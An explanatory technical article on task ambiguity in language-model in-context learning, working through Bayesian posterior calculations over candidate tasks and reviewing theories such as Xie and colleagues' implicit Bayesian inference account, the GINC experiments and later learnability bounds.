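# Task ambiguity and latent task identification in in-context learning

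## Prompts that fit more than one task

Task ambiguity occurs when a prompt, the text that a user gives to a language model, fits more than one task. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A prompt contains a single worked example, with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be to write all the words containing the letter t, or to write all the three-letter words. Writing the first, fourth and fifth words would also fit, though few people would think of it. If the next input is "The train was late", the letter rule gives "The, train, late" and the length rule gives "The, was", and the prompt doesn't show which is right.

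Language models can do tasks of this kind through in-context learning, in which the model works from instructions or examples in the prompt and its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) do not change. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the "few-shot" form as inferring a function from a few input-output examples and applying it to a new input. Each example in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the new input is called the query. The prompt may also include instructions, though in the coffee case it does not.

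*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) uses "task" to mean any function from inputs to outputs, so recommending articles to Pat and recommending articles to Avery are different tasks. The latent task is the unobserved rule or intention that generated the demonstrations and determines the right answer to the query. The intended task is the one the user has in mind, whether or not the prompt singles it out, and a rival task is any other task that fits the prompt. In most experiments the latent and intended tasks are the same, because the researcher picks a rule and generates the demonstrations from it, but an ordinary user's examples may not express what the user wants.

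A separating input is one for which the intended task and a rival task require different answers. "The train was late" separates the two coffee rules, but both rules return "The, tea, hot" for "The tea is hot". A user who sent only sentences like the second would never learn that the prompt was ambiguous.

Breslow and colleagues define a prompt as ambiguous for a given query if some other function matches the one that produced the demonstrations on every demonstrated input but differs from it on the query. If every conceivable function counts, such a function always exists, because a function can match any finite list of examples and do anything elsewhere. Whether a prompt is ambiguous therefore depends on the set of candidate tasks. Breslow and colleagues use 100 transformations of eight-bit strings, including copying the string and reversing it. A demonstration that maps 10011001 to itself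 fits both. They calculate that with eight or more randomly drawn demonstrations, the chance that another candidate fits them all but gives a different answer to the query is at most 1%. They point out that without this check, a test could penalise a model for an answer consistent with everything it had seen.

Honovich and colleagues similarly found that five demonstrations usually resolved the ambiguity in everyday language tasks, such as forming plurals or making a sentence more formal. In 23 of their 24 tasks, at least 80% of people who read five demonstrations could write the correct instruction.

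Results are less reassuring when a user picks demonstrations without considering what other tasks they fit. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who wants a model to write commands that create cloud storage for named people. Both demonstrations happened to use Japanese names and place the storage in a Japanese region. The query asked for storage for Margaret Richards, which left unclear whether it should go in Japan, like the others, or in a region that matched her name. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a leading model of that year, produced both kinds of answer, and it switched region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user could easily miss the difference in a long command with many arguments.

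### Failures that look like task ambiguity

Task ambiguity is only one of several things that can cause a wrong answer. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish it from an ambiguous input to a clear task. For example, a model may be asked whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task is clear, but the sentence lacks the information needed to do it. Rewording the instruction would not help, because the missing fact is whose phone it is.

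Sometimes the task is clear but the model cannot do it, or cannot do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. An audit removed 115 of 251 candidate families of related prompts for ambiguity, faulty reference answers and similar defects. That is a high rate for questions written to be simple, and it suggests how easily ambiguity can be mistaken for inability when a test is unaudited. On the remaining prompts, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when success required a correct answer on all four tries at each of four close variants. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a model that miscounted the mugs most likely understood what to count.

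A model may also ignore a clear instruction even when it can do the task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models multiple-choice questions and told them to select an incorrect option. This instruction allows several options but clearly rules out the correct one. They measured how often a model selected the correct option anyway, counting only questions it got right under the usual instruction, because a model that doesn't know the answer could pick an incorrect option by mistake. On a set of middle-school reading questions, the rate was 95.7% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and 4.2% for the one with 27 billion.

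Larger models still have this problem. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final reply but violated an instruction. The designers built these tasks by adding instructions to problems that a reference model could solve without them, so the share partly reflects the benchmark's design.

Running the model again with the task stated in full can help tell these cases apart. If the error disappears, ambiguity is the likely explanation. Otherwise, the model either cannot do the task or is not following the instruction. The test is imperfect because a fuller instruction can also make a hard task easier. *AM-Bench* (2026) applies this comparison to agents, using fully specified and underspecified versions of the same task. It separates ambiguity, where a request has several reasonable readings, from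 missingness, where the request omits a key requirement. Both are task ambiguity under the definition used here, because a missing requirement also leaves several tasks consistent with the prompt.

Researchers can also rule out ambiguity in advance. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) verified that their demonstrations fit only one candidate concept before asking models to state it. The models often labelled new cases accurately but described the concept wrongly, typically by including irrelevant attributes. Since the demonstrations were unambiguous, these errors can be attributed to the models.

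### Where the term comes from

The term "task ambiguity" is older than prompting. Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, used it for a problem in few-shot meta-learning, where a system trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. The system learns from earlier tasks what kinds of task to expect, but Finn and colleagues argued that even the best possible expectations may not be enough to identify the new task if its examples contain too little information.

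In one experiment, Finn and colleagues used photographs of faces. Each training task was to recognise faces with two particular attributes. At test time the system received five positive examples that shared three attributes, so three different pairs fit the examples equally well. The standard method produces one classifier, so it could capture only one of the three tasks. Their modified version draws several classifiers at random, and these covered 1.94 of the three tasks on average, with accuracy of 87.8% against 89.0% for the standard method. In a separate curve-fitting experiment, the modified method requested labels at separating inputs, choosing the points where its sampled curves disagreed most. Its error fell faster than that of the standard method with randomly chosen points.

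Unlike in-context learning, Finn and colleagues' system adjusted its weights for each new task, but the difficulty is the same. Tamkin and colleagues applied the term to language models. Li and colleagues give the example of a reader who enjoys tennis articles. The reader might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, and a few sample articles may not reveal whether they would enjoy tennis-themed satire. The theoretical paper *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) treats task ambiguity as a quantity that falls on average as the context grows and vanishes as one task comes to dominate.

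### Weighing two tasks against the evidence

Probability theory gives a precise account of what a demonstration contributes. In AmbiBench, Tamkin and colleagues' benchmark, the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" has the label X, and "The researcher is in the museum" has the label Y. X might mean that the sentence mentions an animal (the "animal" task) or an outdoor place (the "outdoors" task).

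The prior over tasks is the weight each task has before the prompt is taken into account. For a language model, training sets this prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 0.7 for "animal" and 0.3 for "outdoors", and that 95% of labels follow the true rule and 5% are wrong. The likelihood of a demonstration under a task is the probability of that demonstration if the task is the true one. Here the sentences are equally probable under both tasks, so only the labels affect the comparison. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior over tasks, which is the weight of each task after accounting for the demonstrations.

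The duck sentence has an animal and an outdoor place, so both rules predict X, and the observed X has likelihood 0.95 under each. The products are 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, which rescale to the original 0.7 and 0.3. The researcher sentence has neither an animal nor an outdoor place, so both rules predict Y, and the weights again stay the same. A hundred more sentences of these two kinds would not change the weights, because each multiplies both products by the same factor. A mislabelled duck sentence would not change them either, because its label would be equally improbable under both rules.

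If we add "The bear is in the museum" with the label Y, that label has likelihood 0.05 under the "animal" rule, which predicts X, and 0.95 under the "outdoors" rule, which predicts Y. Multiplying each rule's previous probability by its likelihood gives 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for "animal" and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for "outdoors". These sum to 0.32, so the probability of "outdoors" is now 0.285 / 0.32, or about 0.89.

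| Demonstration added | Likelihood under "animal" | Likelihood under "outdoors" | Posterior for "animal" | Posterior for "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The duck is in the canyon: X | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The researcher is in the museum: Y | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The bear is in the museum: Y | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The prior favoured the other task over "outdoors" by more than two to one, but the single separating example outweighs it. A second separating example whose label also fits "outdoors" would raise that task's weight to about 0.99. For the query "The hiker is in the meadow", a predictor that averages over the two tasks gives X a probability of 0.32 before the bear example and 0.85 after it.

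KL divergence is the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over another, so it measures how much evidence to expect from one demonstration. If "outdoors" is the true task, 95% of labels on a sentence like the bear one favour "outdoors" by a factor of 19, whose natural logarithm is about 2.94, and the other 5% favour "animal" by the same factor. The average advantage is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or about 2.65. On a sentence like the duck one, it is zero. If a quarter of the demonstrations separate the two tasks, the average is about 0.66 per demonstration. If none do, it stays at zero however long the prompt becomes.

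Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran a version of this calculation in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, again with 5% label noise. Their three tasks were adding, subtracting and multiplying two numbers modulo 17. All three give 0 on the input (0, 0), so prompts made only of that input provided no evidence about which task was being demonstrated, at any length they tried up to 64 demonstrations.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the choice of examples matters for large language models. In one task, the model had to match countries to sports. They prepared ten demonstrations that several plausible rules could explain and ten that pointed more strongly to one rule, and kept the prompt format and test questions the same. With two demonstrations, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27% with the ambiguous set and 42% with the identifying set. With eight, its score fell to 20% with the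 ambiguous set and rose to 60% with the identifying set.

That result is less conclusive than the arithmetic. The two sets contained different examples, which may have differed in more than ambiguity, and the label "ambiguous" rested on a judgement about which rules are plausible, not on a full list of alternatives. Results were also less clear on a second task, matching companies to people. The identifying set still produced higher scores at every number of demonstrations, but the large model's score with it fell from 94% with two demonstrations to 85% with eight.

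## In-context learning as inference over latent tasks

The calculation with the duck and the bear began with two named tasks and a made-up prior. A language model is given neither when it trains to predict the next word of ordinary documents. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model learns both from those documents. Documents come in different kinds, and predicting the next word well depends on working out which kind a document is. They argued that the same ability can identify the task behind a set of demonstrations.

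Their main example is a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, assigned the highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and a list of unrelated people with their nationalities does not look much like natural text.

### Documents and their concepts

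The theory is based on a hidden Markov model, a random process for producing sequences. At each step, the process is in one of a fixed set of states, which an observer cannot see. The current state determines the probabilities of the next visible token (a word or piece of a word). The process then moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current one.

Xie and colleagues model the writing of a document in two steps. The writer draws a concept, θ, from a prior p(θ), then generates the text with a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on θ. The concept stays fixed throughout the document. In a Wikipedia biography, for instance, the usual transitions go from name to nationality to occupation.

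A concept in this sense is broader than a task. The biography concept covers both giving a person's nationality and giving the occupation that follows it. The latent task depends on both the concept and where each demonstration starts.

A predictor that knew the concept could simply use that concept's transition probabilities. Without that knowledge, it has to average over the concepts:

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | prompt, θ) × p(θ | prompt)

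Here y is a candidate for the next token, the sum runs over all concepts θ, and p(θ | prompt) is the posterior weight of each. If concepts vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. It extends the two-task average from the duck and bear example to every concept in the training data.

The formula is another way of writing the probability of the next token given the prompt, so any predictor that matches the training distribution exactly must agree with it, however the predictor works internally. Xie and colleagues call the inference implicit because the model need not contain a list of concepts or a step that applies Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference, in which the model finds the rule once, during training,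 and reuses it for every later prompt. The model also inherits whatever assumptions the training mixture contains.

### What n demonstrations do to a rival

In the theory, a prompt consists of n demonstrations and a query. Each demonstration has k tokens, the last of which is the answer. A delimiter, such as a newline, follows each demonstration. A single concept, θ*, generates all the demonstrations and the query.

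To compare a rival concept θ with θ*, let r be the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration:

r = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

Bayes' rule then gives the rival's weight relative to the true concept:

p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [ p(θ) / p(θ*) ] × exp(n·r)

If r settles at a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, so the fixed ratio of the priors eventually stops mattering. If r is zero, as it was for the duck and researcher sentences, the weights stay where they started. Showing that r settles below zero is difficult because prompts are not the kind of text that the concepts describe.

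### Why prompts are improbable text

In a biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". A prompt contains an abrupt transition like this after every demonstration, so it is improbable text even under the concept that generated its demonstrations. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to the steps from a label to the delimiter and from the delimiter to the next input, which rarely occur in training documents. Standard theorems about posterior convergence to the truth don't apply because they typically assume independent observations drawn from the model's own distribution.

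Improbable text does no harm if it lowers every concept's likelihood equally, which is why the mislabelled duck sentence was harmless. But if a rival concept described tables, in which line breaks are common, every newline in the prompt would raise the rival's likelihood relative to the correct concept's. More demonstrations would not reduce this error, because each one adds another newline.

Xie and colleagues limit this error with assumptions about the delimiter. Only certain hidden states can emit it, and those states emit nothing else. A delimiter therefore shows that the process is in one of these states, and earlier text can affect the next demonstration only by influencing which one. They also assume a limit on how much more likely a delimiter can be under one concept than under another. These assumptions let them treat the demonstrations as nearly independent, with an error of a constant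 factor for each. A newline fits the assumptions fairly well because it occurs in all sorts of text, but a delimiter that looked like part of the input would not fit them.

Two more assumptions concern the demonstrations. The distribution of their starting states must be close to what θ* would produce after a delimiter. Every transition between hidden states must also have nonzero probability under θ*, since otherwise a single unusual transition between demonstrations could rule out the true concept.

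### How much evidence is enough

The main result depends on what Xie and colleagues call distinguishability. For every rival θ, it requires

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the evidence that one demonstration supplies against the rival, summed over its k tokens. The right side is the most evidence that the mismatch between prompts and documents can contribute in the rival's favour, through unusual starting points and delimiters. By Theorem 1, if the condition holds, the model's top answer converges on the most probable answer under the true concept as n grows, which gives the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve.

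Suppose each demonstration provides 0.5 nats of evidence (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms) and the mismatch reduces this by at most 0.2. Then r is about −0.3 at worst. At that value, one demonstration multiplies the rival's relative weight by exp(−0.3), or 0.74. Five demonstrations multiply it by 0.22, ten by about 0.05, and twenty by 0.002.

A relative weight of 0.05 can still leave substantial uncertainty. With four such rivals and equal priors, the true concept would hold about 83% of the weight after ten demonstrations. A single rival that started with nine times the true concept's prior would still hold 31%. If the mismatch were 0.6 nats instead of 0.2, the theorem would guarantee nothing, but the rival might still lose because the bound allows for the worst case.

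The worst-case term ε_start equals log(1/c), where c is a lower limit on the probability that θ* gives to any starting state. With 100 hidden states, c cannot exceed 0.01, so the term is at least 4.6 nats. The bear sentence supplied about 2.65 nats on average, so it would fail this test even with a delimiter that favoured no concept. The theorem shows that demonstrations can overcome the mismatch in principle, but it's a poor guide to how many a real prompt needs.

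The sum on the left includes the input tokens as well as the answer. Only the labels counted in the duck and bear calculation, but here a sequence of names that looks like the start of a biography is already evidence for the biography concept. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab concludes that the inputs, the outputs, the formatting and the pairing of inputs with outputs can all help locate the concept.

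Xie and colleagues tested GPT-3 for this effect on LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five that were more than twice as long, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short demonstrations to match the length of the longer prompt gave 69.6%, and using ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are small.

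When distinguishability fails, there are weaker guarantees. A rival that fails the condition must be close to the true concept, so mistaking one for the other may add little error. If the total discrepancy over a demonstration is at most ε, the average over its last k − 1 tokens is at most ε/(k − 1). But the error is measured only on the answer, and all of the discrepancy could fall there. Theorem 2 deals with this by assuming that a concept's output probabilities vary smoothly with the concept. Theorem 3 instead lets the query stop at a random length, so the error is averaged over positions. In both cases, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. Neither result helps much with the "animal" and "outdoors" tasks, which differ only in the label.

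### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial language, GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). Each hidden state combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as nationality. Each pair corresponds to a token, a meaningless string of letters, in a table of ten entities by ten properties. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next, while the property changes according to the concept.

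The training data contained 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens, drawn from five equally likely concepts. The researchers built prompts with up to 64 demonstrations, each three to ten tokens long. They defined the correct answer as the most probable one under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score was possible.

They trained transformers (the kind of network behind GPT-3) and an LSTM (an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary). Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. The table gives the results for 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs.

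| Model | Parameters | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Larger vocabularies made the task easier because fewer hidden states shared a token, so the state was easier to infer. The LSTM performed best and had the fewest parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that its design may suit hidden Markov models. Its success also shows that in-context learning does not require a transformer.

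Three further experiments removed parts of the set-up, each with a four-layer transformer:

- After training on a single concept, extra demonstrations no longer improved accuracy.
- In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though this data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.
- A model trained on the usual five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones.

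The first two results support the claim that the ability comes from the mixture of concepts, not from mere exposure to varied sequences. The last result shows that the ability was narrow. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) used GINC again and also reported failure when the data did not match the topic.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders for each of ten sets of four demonstrations, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. Simple Bayesian updating on independent examples gives the same posterior in any order. In GINC, order can affect even a perfect predictor's predictions because reordering changes the junctions between demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from this and how much from imperfect training.

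In a variant with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with the first few demonstrations than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure caused the initial drop. That would fit the theory, in which each demonstration adds both evidence about the task and mismatch with the pretraining data.

### Guarantees for a finite number of demonstrations

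Theorem 1 applies only in the limit of unlimited demonstrations and perfect training. To get results for finite numbers of examples, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, adapted a standard framework from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning. In this framework, a class of tasks is learnable if, for any chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of examples ensures an error rate within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

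Their version counts training documents and demonstrations separately, and one model with fixed weights has to succeed on every task in the class. The learning is efficient if neither number grows faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Training text is again a mixture of concepts, but the concepts no longer have to be hidden Markov models. Wies and colleagues make four assumptions:

- With enough training documents, the model's next-token probabilities come as close as desired to the true ones in every context.
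- Within a concept, the text before a newline is nearly independent of the text after it. A constant c₁ measures how nearly, and equals 1 for exact independence.
- Every concept gives every token a probability above some constant c₂ in every context, so no odd junction can rule out the true concept.
- Every concept has a prior weight of at least c₃.

The central lemma adds a condition similar to distinguishability. If the KL divergence between the true concept and every other concept exceeds 8 × log(1/(c₁c₂)), then the likelihood of each other concept relative to the true one falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The main theorem concludes that the tasks are efficiently learnable in context, provided that the best answer to a query leads the others by a large enough margin. The theorem as printed omits the factor of 8, but its proof relies on the lemma. The proof shows that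 small errors in training or in identifying the concept do not change the choice when one answer is clearly best, and that choosing the wrong answer adds little to the error rate when two are almost equally probable.

Efficient learning in this sense may still need many demonstrations. With demonstrations of 20 tokens, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.0001, a KL divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof gives about 163 demonstrations, although a single one would on average favour the true concept by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, before allowing for mismatch. Later, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proved exponential convergence for mixtures of task types, and *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) related the rate to properties of the training distribution.

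Wies and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The demonstrations only shift weight among concepts the model acquired in training. Their lemma holds even when the labels are randomly flipped, and they connect this with experiments in which random labels barely reduced accuracy.

The lemma's conditions explain much of this. In the paper's set-up, the label is a single token, which can supply at most log(1/c₂) nats, and the threshold is at least eight times that. Two tasks can therefore meet the condition only if their inputs also differ, and then the inputs alone provide much of the information needed to identify the task. The "animal" and "outdoors" tasks could never meet it. Bayes' rule can still separate them, as it did with the bear sentence, but only if the labels are correct.

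### How well the premises hold

Xie and colleagues assume a predictor that fits its training distribution perfectly. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proved that a predictor with a near-perfect fit can still fail at in-context learning. They took a mixture of hidden Markov models that supports in-context learning and swapped its top two answers only on sequences structured like prompts. The altered predictor gets those prompts wrong, but they are so rare in the training distribution that the average loss barely changes. If a delimiter never has more than a one-in-ten chance of coming next, altering the predictor on prompts with ten demonstrations raises the average loss by less than a ten-billionth of a nat.

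This proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training produces them. Reizinger and colleagues point out that real models do learn in context and attribute this to inductive biases, which lead training towards some solutions over others with equal loss. The GINC results show a milder version of this effect. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers both reached a validation loss of 1.33, but their accuracies were 81% and 85%. The LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but scored 96%.

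Wies and colleagues allow for imperfect training, but they require the predictions to be accurate in every context, however rare. That requirement excludes the altered predictor whenever the correct answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such accuracy, because it rewards accuracy on average. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* separates the error into the gap between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. When the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training, only the bound on the gap gets worse.

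The assumption of a fixed set of concepts is harder to defend for language, because people ask models for combinations of operations that no single type of document contains. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces the list of concepts with a grammar that builds documents from reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating an operation for each item in a list. Inference then runs over every combination the grammar allows.

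Simpler combinations tend to have higher prior weight. A list of countries and capitals might also fit a rule that alternates between capitals and largest cities, but that rule takes more operations to build, so the ideal predictor gives it less weight. Hahn and Goyal prove that, as the prompt grows, the total number of wrong predictions stays below a bound. The bound increases with the complexity of the task and with how hard it is for the grammar to express repetition.

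They also point out that Xie and colleagues implicitly assume that similar text about different people tends to appear together, an arrangement already close to the format of a prompt. The assumption arises because a document in the original model can move from one person to another but not from biographies to tweets.

Hahn and Goyal compared the two kinds of training data in a small artificial world of 30 objects and ten functions. They trained transformers with 85 million parameters on 500 million tokens of each kind. Models trained on a mixture of five hidden Markov models, built to resemble GINC, could not solve the test tasks. Models trained on compositional documents were nearly perfect at applying a single function and at other simple tasks, but only better than chance at sorting examples into two classes. Many of the test tasks combined functions, which favoured the compositional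 data, but the models trained on the mixture also failed at applying a single function.

These results count against a fixed list of concepts but are compatible with the Bayesian account. Hahn and Goyal describe their analysis as Bayesian inference over a larger, open-ended set of tasks. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) similarly distinguishes selecting a task seen in training from composing a new one from simpler tasks seen in training. Xie and colleagues had themselves suggested that a model might handle an unfamiliar pairing of content and form if it had learned general operations such as copying or reordering.

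Inference can identify the right task only if the set of candidate tasks contains it, even when that set is open-ended. Otherwise the posterior puts all its weight on wrong tasks, however many demonstrations the prompt includes. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family, and Wies and colleagues require it to have a minimum prior weight and leave tasks outside the training distribution as an open question.

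Even when the right task is present, the model may not do what the user wants. The theorems concern the process that generated the demonstrations, and they assume the query comes from it too. The cloud-storage prompt broke that assumption because its examples all had Japanese names and its query did not. More examples of the same kind would therefore not have helped.

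## How many demonstrations it takes to single out a task

The theorems of Xie and colleagues and of Wies and colleagues allow for such bad cases that they are little help in estimating how many demonstrations an ordinary prompt needs. A more direct approach is to measure how much doubt a prompt leaves about the task, and then how fast demonstrations reduce it. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* defines the ambiguity of a prompt as one minus the posterior weight of its most probable task:

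ambiguity = 1 − max p(θ | prompt)

where the maximum runs over all tasks θ. In the duck and bear calculation, the ambiguity was 0.30 at the start, stayed at 0.30 after the duck and researcher sentences, and fell to 0.11 after the bear sentence. Two equally probable tasks give an ambiguity of 0.5, and ten give 0.9.

Low ambiguity means that one task is much more likely than the others, but it may not be the task the user intended. The bear sentence changed the most likely task from "animal" to "outdoors". If the user wanted "animal" and had mislabelled the bear, that sentence would have made the prompt less ambiguous but caused it to favour the wrong task.

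For prompts without demonstrations, the paper's first bound limits how far the probability a model gives an answer can be from that answer's probability under the most probable task. The difference is at most the ambiguity of the prompt plus an error term for imperfect training. For example, "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". If the most probable reading has half the weight, ambiguity alone can account for a difference of up to 0.5. The difference is largest when the rival tasks require entirely different answers. When they agree on the query, as the two coffee rules did on "The tea is hot", uncertainty about the task doesn't affect the answer.

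### What each demonstration contributes

In *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Jiang (2023) proposed that when independent messages share one intention, their ambiguities multiply, so two messages with an ambiguity of 0.3 each have a combined ambiguity of 0.09. Under this rule, every demonstration lowers the combined ambiguity, provided that its own ambiguity is below one.

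The duck and researcher sentences are a counterexample to this rule. Each has an ambiguity of 0.3 on its own, so multiplying gives 0.09 for the pair, but Bayes' rule gives 0.3 because neither sentence favours either task. The error arises because Jiang's proof multiplies the joint probabilities of each message and its task, which counts the prior once per message. The prior should count only once, because a prompt has only one task.

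Jiang tested the theory on artificial languages with six intentions. Each intention had its own three letters, but noise sometimes produced another intention's letters. As a prompt gained messages with the same intention, a 21-million-parameter transformer's predictions moved closer to the correct distribution, as the theory predicted. But the six intentions were equally common in the long run. With equal priors, counting the prior too often does not favour any task, so the experiment could not have exposed the error.

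*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* corrects the rule with a constant c, the largest ratio between the prior weights of any two tasks. Its Theorem 17 says that m demonstrations reduce the ambiguity term in the error to at most

(c × ε)^m × (ambiguity of the query)

if the text before each delimiter has no effect on the text after it. To find ε, take the ambiguity a of each demonstration on its own, compute a/(1 − a), and divide the largest result by one minus the ambiguity of the query. The bound shrinks with more demonstrations only if ε is below 1/c.

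Suppose that c is 20 and the query has an ambiguity of 0.5. If each demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.02, then ε is (0.02/0.98)/0.5, or about 0.041, and each demonstration multiplies the bound by about 0.82. It takes 20 demonstrations to bring the bound below 0.01. If each demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.05, the factor is about 2.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the demonstrations may still help.

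A demonstration can have low ambiguity because it contains strong evidence or because the intended task was common to begin with. Ambiguity alone does not distinguish these cases, so the theorem uses the constant c to discount every demonstration by the most that the prior could have contributed.

The paper's proof supports a better bound than the theorem states, because it divides by one minus the query's ambiguity only once, not once per demonstration. The factor for demonstrations with an ambiguity of 0.02 is then about 0.41, and six of them are enough. At 0.05 the factor is 1.05, which still gives no guarantee. This bound also handles the duck sentence correctly when "animal" is the intended task. In that case, c is 0.7/0.3 and a/(1 − a) is 0.3/0.7, so the factor is exactly 1 and the sentence leaves the bound unchanged.

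### Where the theorem stops applying

Theorem 17 assumes that each demonstration alone, and the query alone, already makes the intended task the most probable one. The demonstrations can therefore only strengthen a guess that was right from the start. The bear calculation falls outside the theorem because the prior favoured "animal" and the demonstration overturned it. So does the Einstein prompt if the model favours nationality and the user wants professions. Overturning a default is one of the main reasons to add demonstrations, and Bayes' rule can account for it.

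The full statement also includes a penalty for dependence between demonstrations. The penalty multiplies the bound by e^(2nφ) for each demonstration, where n is the maximum context length in tokens and φ limits how much the text before a delimiter can change the log-probability of a token after it. With a context of 1,000 tokens and φ of only 0.001, the penalty is about 7.4, which raises the factor of 0.82 to about 6.

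The error term for training is a more serious problem. It grows with V^(n+2), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and n is the context length, and shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of training text. For a toy language with 100 tokens and contexts of ten tokens, V^(n+2) is 100¹², or 10²⁴. Ignoring constants, it would take about 10⁹⁶ training tokens to bring the error term down to one. Two probabilities can never differ by more than one, so the bound rules nothing out until then. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and real contexts are far longer, so the theorem describes an ideal predictor and guarantees nothing about any model in use.

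The paper also claims that enlarging the set of possible tasks can only lower a prompt's ambiguity, because it adds candidates for the highest posterior weight. The proof takes the maximum of the same posterior over a smaller set and then over a larger one. But the weights must sum to one over each set, so adding a task that fits the prompt reduces the weights of the others. Suppose two tasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a third is added with half their combined weight. After rescaling, the largest weight is 0.47, and the ambiguity has risen from 0.30 to 0.53. It would fall only if the new task had more than 2.3 times the combined weight of the first two. In general, a prompt is more ambiguous when more candidate tasks fit it.

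Another theorem in the paper covers chain-of-thought demonstrations, which show the intermediate steps as well as the answer. If any two sequences of steps that fit the prompt differ in more than K places, the exponent rises from m to m × K, so ten demonstrations with K = 3 would count as thirty. Worked steps plausibly provide more evidence than answers alone, but the bound doesn't establish how much more, because the constant in front of it grows by a factor of 1/c₂ with every demonstration, where c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of a demonstration's question under the most likely task. If c₂ is one in a million, each demonstration multiplies the constant by a million, while its three steps, at a factor of 0.82 per step, reduce the bound by less than half.

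### The closest rival sets the pace

Measuring demonstrations by their likelihood ratios avoids the repeated penalty for the prior. Tong and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a finite set of tasks. With enough demonstrations N, the error in the predicted answer is at most

β × e^(−αN) + (the model's departure from the ideal predictor)

The bound requires a positive KL divergence between the demonstration distributions of any two tasks. This resembles the distinguishability condition of Xie and colleagues, but without an allowance for unnatural transitions between demonstrations. The rate α depends on whichever other task is hardest to distinguish from the intended one. The prior affects only β, which does not grow with N.

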